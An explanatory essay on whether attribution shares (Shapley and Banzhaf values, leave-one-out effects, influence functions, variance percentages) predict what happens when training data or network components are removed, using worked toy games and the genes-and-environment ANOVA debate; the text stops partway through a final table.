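# Do attribution shares predict what happens when part of a model or its training data is removed?

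## Shares of credit and the interventions they might predict

Attribution in machine learning means dividing responsibility for a model's behaviour among sources such as training examples, the random numbers drawn during training, or components of the finished network. The output is usually a list of scores, and people tend to read a high score as a forecast that removing that part will reduce the behaviour. For some methods, that forecast is the stated goal. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. Other methods divide a total into shares, and using those shares to predict the effect of removal requires a separate argument.

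### Behaviours, training and parts

A behaviour here is a number measured on a model, such as the loss on a test sentence (a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct next word a lower probability), a logit difference (the gap between the raw scores the model gives to two possible answers), or the percentage of prompts the model refuses. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), which studies how models respond to pushback from users, uses the logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's probability to that of one fixed wrong answer. Fixing the pair of answers keeps scores comparable across questions, whatever answer the model currently prefers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation calls for, so a raw count has to be compared with a baseline from prose with a similar purpose.

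A neural network is a function with very many adjustable weights. Training starts with random weights. Each training step runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample replies and often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and receives a reward score for them.

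Training depends on random draws, which can be reproduced by reusing the same seed, the integer that starts a random number generator. The draws set the initial weights, the order of the data, any augmentation (such as random crops or flips of training images) and dropout, the random silencing of units during training. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, studied image generators whose loss also adds fresh random noise at every step. With all three of their seeded sources of randomness held fixed, 24 repeat runs still ended with weights that differed by 5–6% of their size, because of rounding on parallel hardware, but the image-quality score barely changed. Fine-tuning from a fixed starting model involves fewer random draws, but how much the seed matters still depends on the behaviour one measures. In the speech models of *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), the seed could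 affect only data order and dropout. Six seeds gave word error rates within 0.04 percentage points of one another on recordings like the training data, but 8.57 points apart on a different collection.

A part is whatever receives credit: a training example or a group of them, a random seed, or a component of the network such as a neuron, a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). Researchers choose how large a part is. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that score single word fragments and methods that score whole domains of training data. An attribution score is the number that a method assigns to one part for one behaviour. A part's share is its score divided by the sum of all the parts' scores.

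### Three families of score

The most direct approach is to remove a part and measure what changes. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in behaviour when developers retrain without that example and keep all the others. This takes one training run per example. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages the difference a part makes over every order in which the parts could be added. Deng and colleagues note that Shapley values of training data sum to the performance of the whole set, which makes them true shares. But the average includes many small training sets that nobody intends to use. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices for crediting input features, sets out a separate principle that the sign of a feature's score should agree with the effect of removing that feature from the full set. A method can violate this principle even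 if it satisfies the usual fairness conditions.

Derivatives can be used to estimate the effect of removal without retraining. An influence function gives the rate at which a model's output changes as the weight of one training example changes by a tiny amount. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that deleting one of *n* examples amounts to lowering its weight by 1/*n*, so the effect can be estimated by multiplying the rate by that change in weight. The estimate works if the rate stays roughly constant over the change. Components have gradient scores too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* multiplies the difference in a head's or neuron's output with and without user feedback by the sensitivity of the behaviour to that output. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric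 AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that data and component methods share most of their techniques. The methods differ in what they examine, since data scores concern the training process and component scores mainly concern the trained network.

Researchers calculate variance percentages from many runs, varying a factor such as the seed for the initial weights, recording the spread in outcomes and assigning part of that spread to the factor. One method, which *Technical Report* (2026) applies to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, redraws the random input of one factor, holds the rest fixed, and compares the resulting differences with those between two independent draws. A high percentage means that redrawing the factor changes the outcome a lot, but the percentage has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the outcome would rise or fall. These percentages also don't always form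 shares of a whole. Dufour and colleagues found that varying only the training noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation in image quality, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. Squaring these figures to get variances still gives a sum of about 130%.

That surplus is a sign of interaction. Scores are additive if removing a group changes the behaviour by the sum of its members' scores, and interaction is the difference between the group's actual effect and that sum. Suppose either of two identical documents is enough to teach a chatbot a phrase. Removing only one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the phrase, so both leave-one-out scores are zero and the whole effect is interaction. If the chatbot instead needs two different documents to learn the phrase, removing either one eliminates it, so adding the two scores counts the effect twice.

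### Four interventions

Dividing credit for an output is a different problem from predicting the effect of an intervention. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about input features, where most methods give a causal effect only under assumptions that their users rarely state. Training data and model components add a further complication, because "remove it" can mean at least four things.

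- **Ablation.** Replace a component's output in the finished network with a fixed or sampled value, do no further training, and measure the behaviour. (The choice of value affects the result.)
- **Same-run retraining.** Run training again without some of the data, keeping the initial weights, the order of the remaining data and every other random draw.
- **Fresh retraining.** Train new models with new seeds, some with the data and some without, and compare the averages.
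- **Continued training.** Remove a component and then carry on training the damaged network.

A hypothetical chatbot has picked up an unwanted phrase, "little goblin", and uses it in 40 of every 1,000 replies. One attention head has the highest component score for the phrase, and 500 replies in the fine-tuning data have the highest data scores. The figures below are invented but consistent with each other.

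| Intervention | Uses per 1,000 replies | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the head | 40 falls to 6 | Little else in the finished network produces the phrase |
| Repeat the same run without the 500 replies | 40 falls to 15 | Other documents also teach it |
| Train fresh models without the 500 replies | Average falls from 12 to 9 | The original seed was unlucky, and most runs hardly pick the phrase up |
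| Ablate the head and continue fine-tuning | 40 falls to 6, then climbs to 35 | The data still favour the phrase, and other heads learn it |

An engineer who wants to patch the current model right away needs the first row, while one planning next year's model will find the third much more relevant.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That share measures where the word occurred, not what caused it. It was still a fair guide for the deployed model, since mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped when OpenAI retired the personality. If Nerdy users had switched to replies with the ordinary rate of goblins, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. The reward designed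 for Nerdy had favoured creature words, and the habit had spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples of the habit, which retiring the personality did not remove.

OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own outputs become later training data. In such a loop, there are two ways to retrain a model without one example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes training the model on the later data already recorded from letting it generate new data of its own. The two give the same result when the data set is fixed, but generally not in reinforcement learning. Rege constructs a simple case in which the example's effects under the two methods have opposite signs, so an example can suppress a behaviour when the recorded data is replayed but promote it when the model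 collects its own.

The gap between same-run and fresh retraining comes from the seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that if identical data can produce different models, no function of the data can predict the differences between them. A data score can at best predict the average over fresh runs, so some error will remain however good the method is. Fixing every random draw removes that error, but the answer then applies only to one particular run. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that variation from initial weights and batches often obscured the effect of a single example. Results for larger parts of the data seem steadier. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the pattern of which domains contributed most was broadly the same across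 seeds in two sizes of small language model.

A correct prediction of the average effect of removal can miss changes in how much outcomes vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats removal as a change in the whole distribution of outcomes over new training runs. In a small curve-fitting task, removing the example with the largest effect on that distribution shifted the mean only modestly but made results vary far more between runs. Removing a different example shifted the mean the most. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a document whose deletion leaves the average rate of a phrase unchanged but makes a model with an extreme rate more likely.

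These discrepancies can arise even when the scores are accurate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simple classifier of clothing images whose weights have a single best setting, which let them compute the effects precisely. They varied the behaviour, the intervention and the training process one at a time. Ranking examples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on a logit. Removing an example and increasing its weight also produced different orders. The ranking after one small training step had almost no correlation with the ranking from the influence function, which assumes that training settles into a new optimum. A score that fails to predict the effect of one intervention may therefore still predict the effect of another well.

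### Where the inference matters

Developers who filter data to remove a behaviour usually rank examples by score and delete the highest-scoring ones. Deng and colleagues observe that this procedure and its variants assume that a group's influence is at least approximately the sum of its members' influences. These developers also want to know what happens when a model is retrained from scratch, since the next model will normally have its own random seeds. Many outsiders cannot retrain at all. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for people who have only the finished model, in which they train it further with and without an example and compare the results. This measures how sensitive the model is to the example now, rather than how much the example contributed in the past.

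People who edit or prune networks rely on component scores. In a small model described in *AI Mental Models* (2026), switching off one of five internal states after training left the correlation between predictions and targets at 0.85, while switching off another cut it to 0.26. Someone pruning the model would readily discard the first. If training resumes after the removal, though, performance can change again. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) reports that disabling a pathway in small recurrent networks sharply reduced accuracy on two tasks. Retraining just the output layer recovered part of the lost accuracy on one task and little on the other. The timing of the removal can also matter. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026), small simulated brain networks learned their task in all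 13 runs that lacked a certain type of neuron from the start, but failed in 2 of 13 runs when those neurons were lost early in training.

Much of the work on Shapley values for data began with the aim of compensating the people who supply it, but a fair share need not predict the loss from removing their data. If two archives had identical contents, each would earn half of their joint value, yet a developer who dropped only one would lose nothing. Anyone negotiating a licence renewal should know whether a figure represents a fair share or the loss from removal.

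Researchers who compare models also want to know which source of run-to-run noise to control. Measuring this on large models costs too much, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, so the evidence comes from small ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. On these figures, which are rough with so few runs, fixing the data order would have reduced the spread by about 7%, even though varying it alone produced 88% of the full spread. A researcher who saw only the 88% might have expected fixing the data order to remove most of the noise.

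## What Shapley values imply about removal

The Shapley value has the most mathematics behind it of the scores that divide a total into shares, so one can work out exactly what it implies about removal. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from *n* parts and a value function *v*, also called a utility function, which gives the behaviour *v*(*S*) when only the parts in *S* are present, for every possible set *S*. If the parts are training examples, *v*(*S*) might be the accuracy of a model trained on *S* alone. By convention, *v* is zero when no part is present.

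### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of a part is the change in *v* when it arrives, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Many orders put the same set *S* ahead of part *i*, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum is over every set *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The last bracket is the marginal contribution of *i* to *S*. The factor before the bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

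*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. A part that never changes *v* scores zero (null player). Two parts that always make the same difference to *v* get the same score (symmetry). If a behaviour is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). The scores add up to *v* of the full set (efficiency).

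Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the effect of removing every part at once. None of the four axioms requires a part's score to match the effect of removing only that part from the full set. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, report that efficiency is the most disputed of the axioms in machine learning, because many uses need only a ranking, which doesn't change if every score is doubled. Scores that satisfy the other three axioms are called semivalues. Each is a weighted average of a part's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the set the part is added to. The leave-one-out effect is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest set.

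### Two games with the same shares

Suppose that parts A and B yield 10 units of some behaviour if either is present, and that C always adds 2, so the total with all three is 12. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parts can be added. A adds 10 in the half of the orders where it is added before B, and nothing in the rest, so its Shapley value is 5. B's is also 5, and C's is 2. If only A is removed from the full set, B still yields the 10 units, so A's leave-one-out effect is 0. B's is also 0, and C's is 2.

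If the 10 units require both A and B instead of either one, A earns 10 when it arrives after B, which is again half of the orders, and nothing otherwise. The Shapley values are still 5, 5 and 2, but removing either A or B alone now lowers the total by 10. The earlier example of two identical documents is an "either" game, and the example of two documents needed together is a "both" game.

The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every set the same weight:

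β(*i*) = (1 / 2^(*n*−1)) Σ [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

A can be added to four sets: the empty set, B, C, and B with C. It adds 10, 0, 10 and 0 to them in the "either" game, and 0, 10, 0 and 10 in the "both" game. Its Banzhaf value is the average of these contributions, which is 5 in each game. The Banzhaf values happen to sum to the total of 12 here, but they don't always match the total. For example, if any one of three parts is enough to produce 10 units, each part has a Banzhaf value of 2.5, and the values sum to 7.5 instead of 10.

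| Part | Shapley and Banzhaf value, either game | Leave-one-out effect, "either" | Leave-one-out effect, "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 2 | 22 |

No rule can recover the effects of removal from Shapley values alone. Both games have Shapley values of 5, 5 and 2, but removal has different effects in each, so a rule that uses only these values will make the same forecast for both and be wrong about at least one. Using Banzhaf values instead doesn't help.

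We can construct more games with the same Shapley values by adding a third game, worth 10 if exactly one of A and B is present and nothing otherwise. In this third game, A adds 10 if B is absent and subtracts 10 if B is present, so its Shapley value is zero. Adding the third game once to the "both" game produces the "either" game. Adding it twice produces a game in which removing A from the full set *raises* the behaviour by 10, even though A's Shapley value is still 5. A positive share therefore doesn't guarantee that removing a part will lower the behaviour. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, count 2^*n* − *n* − 1 independent changes to *v* that leave every Shapley value the same for *n* parts, which is 4 for three parts and more than a million for twenty.

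### What the averages do predict

A part's Banzhaf value is the average effect of removing it when each of the other parts is present with probability 1/2. The Shapley value is the same average when that probability, *p*, is itself drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the "either" game, A matters only if B is absent, so the average effect of removing A is 10(1 − *p*). In the "both" game, it is 10*p*. Both expressions average to 5 over all values of *p*, but at *p* = 0.9 they are 1 and 9, close to the leave-one-out effects of 0 and 10. Scores computed from training sets that keep 90% of the data can therefore differ between the two games, while the Shapley value is the same in both because it also averages over training sets that keep much less of the data.

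Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, turn this idea into a general account of linear datamodels. A linear datamodel predicts a behaviour by adding a constant and one coefficient for each training example that is present. The analysis codes each example as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and writes the behaviour as a constant, plus a term for each example, plus a term for the product of each pair, each triple and so on. The multipliers are called Fourier coefficients, by analogy with splitting a sound into pure tones. With C left out, and *a* and *b* standing for A and B, the two games are:

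- "Either": 7.5 + 2.5*a* + 2.5*b* − 2.5*ab*
- "Both": 2.5 + 2.5*a* + 2.5*b* + 2.5*ab*

When each example has a 50% chance of being present, these terms are uncorrelated. The best linear predictor therefore consists of the constant and the single-example terms, and its mean squared error is the sum of the other terms' squared coefficients. Adding A changes *a* by 2, so A's coefficient in the datamodel is 2 × 2.5 = 5, which is its Banzhaf value.

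Each of the three varying terms contributes 2.5² = 6.25 to the variance, so the interaction accounts for one third of it in both games. A linear fit explains the other two thirds but still mispredicts the effect of removing A. In the "either" game, it predicts 12.5 with both parts present and 7.5 without A, when the true figure is 10 in both cases. In the "both" game, it predicts 7.5 and 2.5, when the true figures are 10 and 0. The predicted loss from removing A is therefore 5 in each game, while the true loss is 0 in the first and 10 in the second.

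The result of Saunshi and colleagues holds for any inclusion probability once the terms are rescaled. At *p* = 0.9, the interaction's share of the variance falls to 5% in the "both" game but rises to 82% in the "either" game. An additive formula fits redundant parts less well as the training sets approach the full one, because the behaviour changes only in the rare sets that lack both parts.

### When group effects add up

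Real networks often behave more additively than these games. One explanation Saunshi and colleagues give is noise stability. To measure it, two models are trained on random training sets that partly overlap, where ρ = 0 means that the sets are independent and ρ = 1 that they are identical. The noise stability *h* is the product of the two models' outputs, averaged over many such pairs and divided by the average squared output. The squared interaction coefficients can sum to at most (1 − *h*) / (1 − ρ²) of the average squared output. If similar training sets give similar models, *h* is near 1 and interactions can contribute little. This is plausible for large data sets, since both training sets share a common core and the rest of each is a random sample of the same kind of data.

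Saunshi and colleagues estimated the interaction fraction for 1,000 test examples and found it below 0.1 for almost half of them. The fit was worst for examples near the boundary between two answers. But the fraction's denominator, the average squared output, includes the constant term, so a large constant makes the fraction look small. In the "either" game, the fraction is 6.25/75, or 0.083. The game would count among the good fits, although a third of its variance comes from interaction and the forecast for removing A is wrong.

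For a group of examples, their formula adds a correction for every subset with two or more members. Deleting A and B from a random half of the data, which may contain both, one or neither, causes an average loss of 7.5 in the "either" game and 2.5 in the "both" game. The additive part of the formula gives 5 in each game, and the pair's correction adds 2.5 in the "either" game and subtracts 2.5 in the "both" game.

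With larger groups, the corrections can be much larger than the additive part. For example, a model might classify a test image correctly only if more than half of twenty related training images are present. If all twenty are present at first, the model fails only when ten or more are deleted. If each image is present with probability 0.9, the average effect of deleting ten is about 3,400 times the sum of the ten separate effects. Saunshi and colleagues show that with thresholds like this one, the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

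Measuring effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong, can remove the problem. If the probability of a correct answer is a smooth S-shaped (logistic) function of the number of related images, rather than a sudden jump, the log-odds rise in a straight line with that number, and group effects on the log-odds add up exactly. A probability close to 1 can barely rise further, so it hides the contribution of each extra image, whereas log-odds have no ceiling. If the real curve has roughly this shape, an analyst can forecast in log-odds and convert the result to a probability.

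### Valuing training data

In *Data Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. Each part is an example or a whole source of data, and *v*(*S*) is the performance of a model trained on *S*. They considered using the leave-one-out effect but rejected it because it fails their conditions for an equitable valuation. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) pointed out that the same example would get a different value in a different sample from the same source, and proposed averaging its value over such samples. The average describes a typical sample, which may differ from the one a developer has.

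Shapley values can also change with the random seed used in training. Wang and Jia calculated the values of 20 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using neural networks trained with five different seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the ranking from one seed barely predicted the ranking from another. The correlation for Banzhaf values was 0.856.

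They explain the difference with a worst-case measure called the safety margin. For two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every set size, the safety margin is the smallest total error in the performance scores that can reverse their ranking. Total error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all 2^*n* possible sets. With 20 examples, the safety margin is τ for leave-one-out, about 13τ for Shapley and 512τ for Banzhaf, the highest of any semivalue. Errors change the ranking most where the weights are largest, and Banzhaf's weights are all equal. The Banzhaf ranking is safe as long as the root-mean-square error per score stays below τ/2.

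A stable ranking helps forecast the effects of fresh retraining, but the "either" and "both" games show that it is not enough. Stability also did not always help in practice. Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples in 13 data sets. On CIFAR-10, Banzhaf values had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.22, against 0.15 for Shapley values, but on a fraud data set Shapley values did better, with 0.65 against 0.47.

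All these methods need many trained models, but *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduces In-Run Data Shapley, which needs only one. It treats each training step as a separate game, where the value of a set of examples is the change in validation loss (the loss on held-out data) that an update on those examples alone would produce. It adds up each example's Shapley values over all the steps. These totals sum to the loss reduction in that run, so the shares describe one model rather than an average over seeds.

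They still do not predict what happens when the same run is repeated without an example. Each step's game starts from the weights that training on the complete data had produced by then, so leaving an example out of one step has no effect on the later ones. Suppose two identical documents come up at different steps, and one update on either is enough for the model to learn a phrase. The earlier document gets all the credit, but if a developer reran training without it, the model would still learn the phrase from the later one.

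The method also requires users to have the validation data before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out. The original version is specific to plain stochastic gradient descent and, according to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), does not carry over directly to Adam, another popular training algorithm.

### Selecting data by Shapley value

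Developers also use Data Shapley to choose which examples to keep, usually by taking the *k* with the highest values. Published results conflict, with some studies finding large gains over random selection and others none. Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason, which is that Shapley values alone cannot guarantee a better-than-chance choice between two subsets. Suppose an analyst is given the Shapley values of at least three examples and must judge which of two different subsets, neither empty nor complete, would give the better model. The analyst's worst-case chance of being right when the first subset is at least as good, plus the worst-case chance of being right when the second is better, cannot exceed 1, the sum a coin toss achieves.

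They illustrate this with three clients who pool their data to train a model that is tested equally on three kinds of data. In one scenario, each client holds one kind. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same two kinds and client 3 holds the third. Each client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both scenarios. Clients 1 and 2 together reach an accuracy of 2/3 in both. Clients 1 and 3 together reach 2/3 in the first scenario and 100% in the second, so their accuracy can't be predicted from the Shapley values.

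Choosing parts by Shapley value fails in the same way in the "either" game. An analyst who can keep two parts and picks those with the highest Shapley values keeps A and B, which yield 10. A random pair yields 11.3 on average, and C with either A or B yields 12. In the "both" game, though, A and B are the best pair.

The theorem covers arbitrary value functions, including ones that no training process could produce. Its proof reverses a comparison by adding a large enough multiple of a game whose Shapley values are all zero, which for some data sets would push an accuracy above 100%. Wang and colleagues also extend the theorem to leave-one-out scores, but the extension fails for two sets that each lack a single example, because the difference between the missing examples' scores equals the difference in performance between the models trained on those sets.

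Shapley-based selection is reliable under some restrictions. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never hurts performance, the Shapley values rank every clean example at least as high as every bad one. More generally, if each example has a fixed weight and performance never falls as the total weight rises, the *k* examples with the highest Shapley values are the best choice for every *k*. Wang and colleagues got results consistent with this when they trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on sets of 200 examples. With clean data, Shapley-based selection was barely better than an average random subset and sometimes worse. When they flipped a large fraction of the labels, it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

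A correct ranking doesn't tell you the size of the effect. Without C, the "either" and "both" games meet the fixed-weight condition, but the effect of removing A differs by 10 between them.

Tian and colleagues trace the failures to using one number per example. Accuracy averages over many test items, and two examples with equal Shapley values may help with different items or with the same ones. For a single test item, they assume that each training example either never hurts or never helps. They prove that the model tends to get the item right once the sum of the Shapley values of the examples it was trained on exceeds some threshold. Their selection method, NASH, keeps a separate Shapley value for every test item and gives diminishing credit for items that already have plenty of support. It beat random selection and ordinary Shapley-based selection at every subset size in their main tests,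 which included fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B.

The two games differ in their thresholds. The 10 units appear once the Shapley values of whichever of A and B are present add up to 5 in the "either" game, or 10 in the "both" game. Estimating each item's threshold would take a lot of computation, so NASH relies on a general curve of diminishing returns instead. Its success suggests that redundancy is common in these data sets, but a developer still couldn't tell from the Shapley values alone which game describes a particular pair of documents.

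Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a whole subset of the training data at once instead of adding up individual scores. The score is how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without the subset, estimated using a statistical approximation of the network. This handles near-duplicates, which additive group scores count twice. Because the score measures only uncertainty, it doesn't show whether removal would raise or lower the prediction.

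### The dispute over value functions

Much of the criticism of Shapley values concerns input features, such as the income on a loan application, where the analyst has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. A conditional value function averages the model's output over people who share the features that are present, so correlated features vary together. An interventional one fills in the absent features, ignoring those correlations. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, and that the interventional version runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data.

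With a conditional value function, listing a redundant copy of a feature also changes every feature's share. Likewise, in the "either" game, adding an exact copy of A lowers B's Shapley value from 5 to 3.3, although the total stays the same. Kumar and colleagues' other objections apply to both kinds of value function. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. They also describe a model with one input *x* and the score 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* is zero on average. A person with *x* = 1 has the highest possible score, so any change to *x* would lower it, even though the Shapley value of +2 might suggest raising *x* further. They note that the effect of one specific change is only one of the many marginal contributions that the formula averages.

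In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show that exact Shapley values can be zero for features that matter to a prediction and non-zero for features that do not. One of their classifiers returns feature 2 if feature 1 equals 1, and feature 3 otherwise. For the input (1, 0, 1), it returns 0 without using feature 3. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, feature 3 still has a Shapley value of 0.125, half the size of feature 1's −0.25. This is because the Shapley calculation includes feature sets without feature 1, and adding feature 3 to those sets changes the average output.

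Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend Shapley values by arguing that different value functions answer different questions. In one experiment, they predicted loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the population average, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further with interventional values than with conditional ones. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values found more of the 40 because they spread credit over correlated genes instead of reflecting only which genes one fitted model used. Interventional values therefore suit an applicant who wants to understand the bank's model, while conditional values suit a biologist who wants to understand the disease. A similar choice arises when removing heads or neurons, because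 something has to replace the missing component's output.

This defence addresses the objection that there are two value functions, but not the problem of averaging. The loan model is linear in the log-odds of default, so a feature's interventional Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Resetting the feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that amount. The feature's marginal contributions are all equal, so averaging them loses no information. In the "either" and "both" games, the value function is not in dispute, but A has the same Shapley value in both games even though the effect of removing it differs by 10.

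## Why a percentage of variance is not the size of an effect

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, divides up the spread of outcomes across many cases, whereas a Shapley value divides up one outcome. Ronald Fisher developed ANOVA about a century ago, largely for genetics and crop trials. Researchers use the same arithmetic when they report what percentage of the variation between training runs comes from the random seed. The longest dispute over what these percentages mean is about genes and environment.

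### Main effects, interaction and residual

In a crossed design, an experimenter tries every value of one factor with every value of another. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives these invented heights for three breeds of plant and three fertilisers:

| | GM breed | Normal breed | Old breed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive fertiliser | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Average fertiliser | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
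| Cheap fertiliser | 25 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Mean | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

The main effect of a breed or fertiliser is its mean height minus the overall mean of 50. This is +30 for the expensive fertiliser and +5 for the GM breed. Squaring the main effects and adding them over the nine cells gives 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed. The squared differences between the nine heights and 50 sum to 5,550, so fertiliser accounts for 97% of the variance and breed for 3%.

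In this table, the main effects explain every cell exactly (for example, 50 + 30 + 5 = 85). In most tables they leave a remainder in each cell, called the interaction, and the squares of these remainders form a third share. If the farmer grew several plants per cell, differences among plants in the same cell would form a fourth share, the residual. The shares sum to 100% if the factors vary independently, meaning that a plant's breed gives no clue to its fertiliser.

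Engineers who study uncertain inputs to simulations distinguish two percentages of variance for each input. The first-order share counts only the input's main effect, while the total share also includes every interaction that involves the input. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), the two are equal only if the input's contribution is a separate term added to everything else, so comparing them tests for additivity. Total shares can sum to more than 100% because they count an interaction once for each input in it.

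### Genes and environment

Heritability is the share of variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from a heritability of about 80% for IQ that genes must explain much of the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered this kind of reasoning in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), mainly by arguing that heritability does not show how far a change of environment could alter a trait. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely in a new environment. For example, phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder of metabolism, but doctors can control it with a special diet.

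Lewontin says the mistake comes from changing the question. When two men each build part of a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, measuring the amounts of mortar and brick can't show who contributed more. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so geneticists ask how much of a person's deviation from the average is associated with each factor. But the average depends on who is in the population and where they live. Genetic variance may be small because genes hardly affect the trait or because everyone carries the same ones, and the analysis cannot distinguish these cases.

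In Lewontin's view, the norm of reaction would support predictions. It is a graph of the trait against the environment, with one curve for each genotype. Suppose the curves of two genotypes cross, so that the first does better in the cold and the second does better by the same amount in the warm. Averaged over all temperatures, neither genotype is better. But in a population that lives mostly in the cold, an analysis of variance will show a strong genetic effect and little interaction. Lewontin plots real curves from an older experiment on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, and many of them cross.

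The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 2010), contrasts such cases with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law gives the force due to the particle's mass, and Coulomb's law gives the force due to its charge. The two forces add, so a physicist can work out how much each contributes by examining that one particle. But no law gives the height that a plant's genes would produce without an environment. To compare genes and environment, a researcher has to look at other plants, and the answer depends on which plants.

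Northcott (2006), in *Causal Efficacy and the Analysis of Variance*, replies that one definition covers both cases. On this definition, the strength of a cause is the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. A controlled experiment makes the same kind of comparison, and the answer always depends on the alternative and the background. Northcott applies the definition to Sober's story in which Holmes shoots Moriarty. Holmes's shot made all the difference if Watson would not have fired, but none if Watson would have fired in Holmes's place. The second version has the same structure as the "either" game.

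A recommendation can reverse depending on which changes are compared, even in the plant table, where breed and fertiliser do not interact. The farmer now uses each breed and each fertiliser on a third of the plants. Suppose the budget allows either the expensive fertiliser on half of the plants or the GM breed for two thirds of them, with the remaining plants split equally between the other two fertilisers or breeds. The fertiliser raises average height by 7.5 and the breed by 2.5, so the fertiliser is the better purchase. If the choice is instead between the expensive fertiliser on 40% of the plants and the GM breed for all of them, the gains are 3 and 5, and the breed is the better purchase, although fertiliser's share of the variance is 97% in both decisions.

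### One effect, many percentages

Suppose a data set raises a model's test score by 4 points in every training run that includes it, and everything else gives the scores a variance of 1. If a fraction *p* of the runs include the data set, it adds 4² × *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance.

| Runs with the data set | Variance it adds | Total variance | Its share | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
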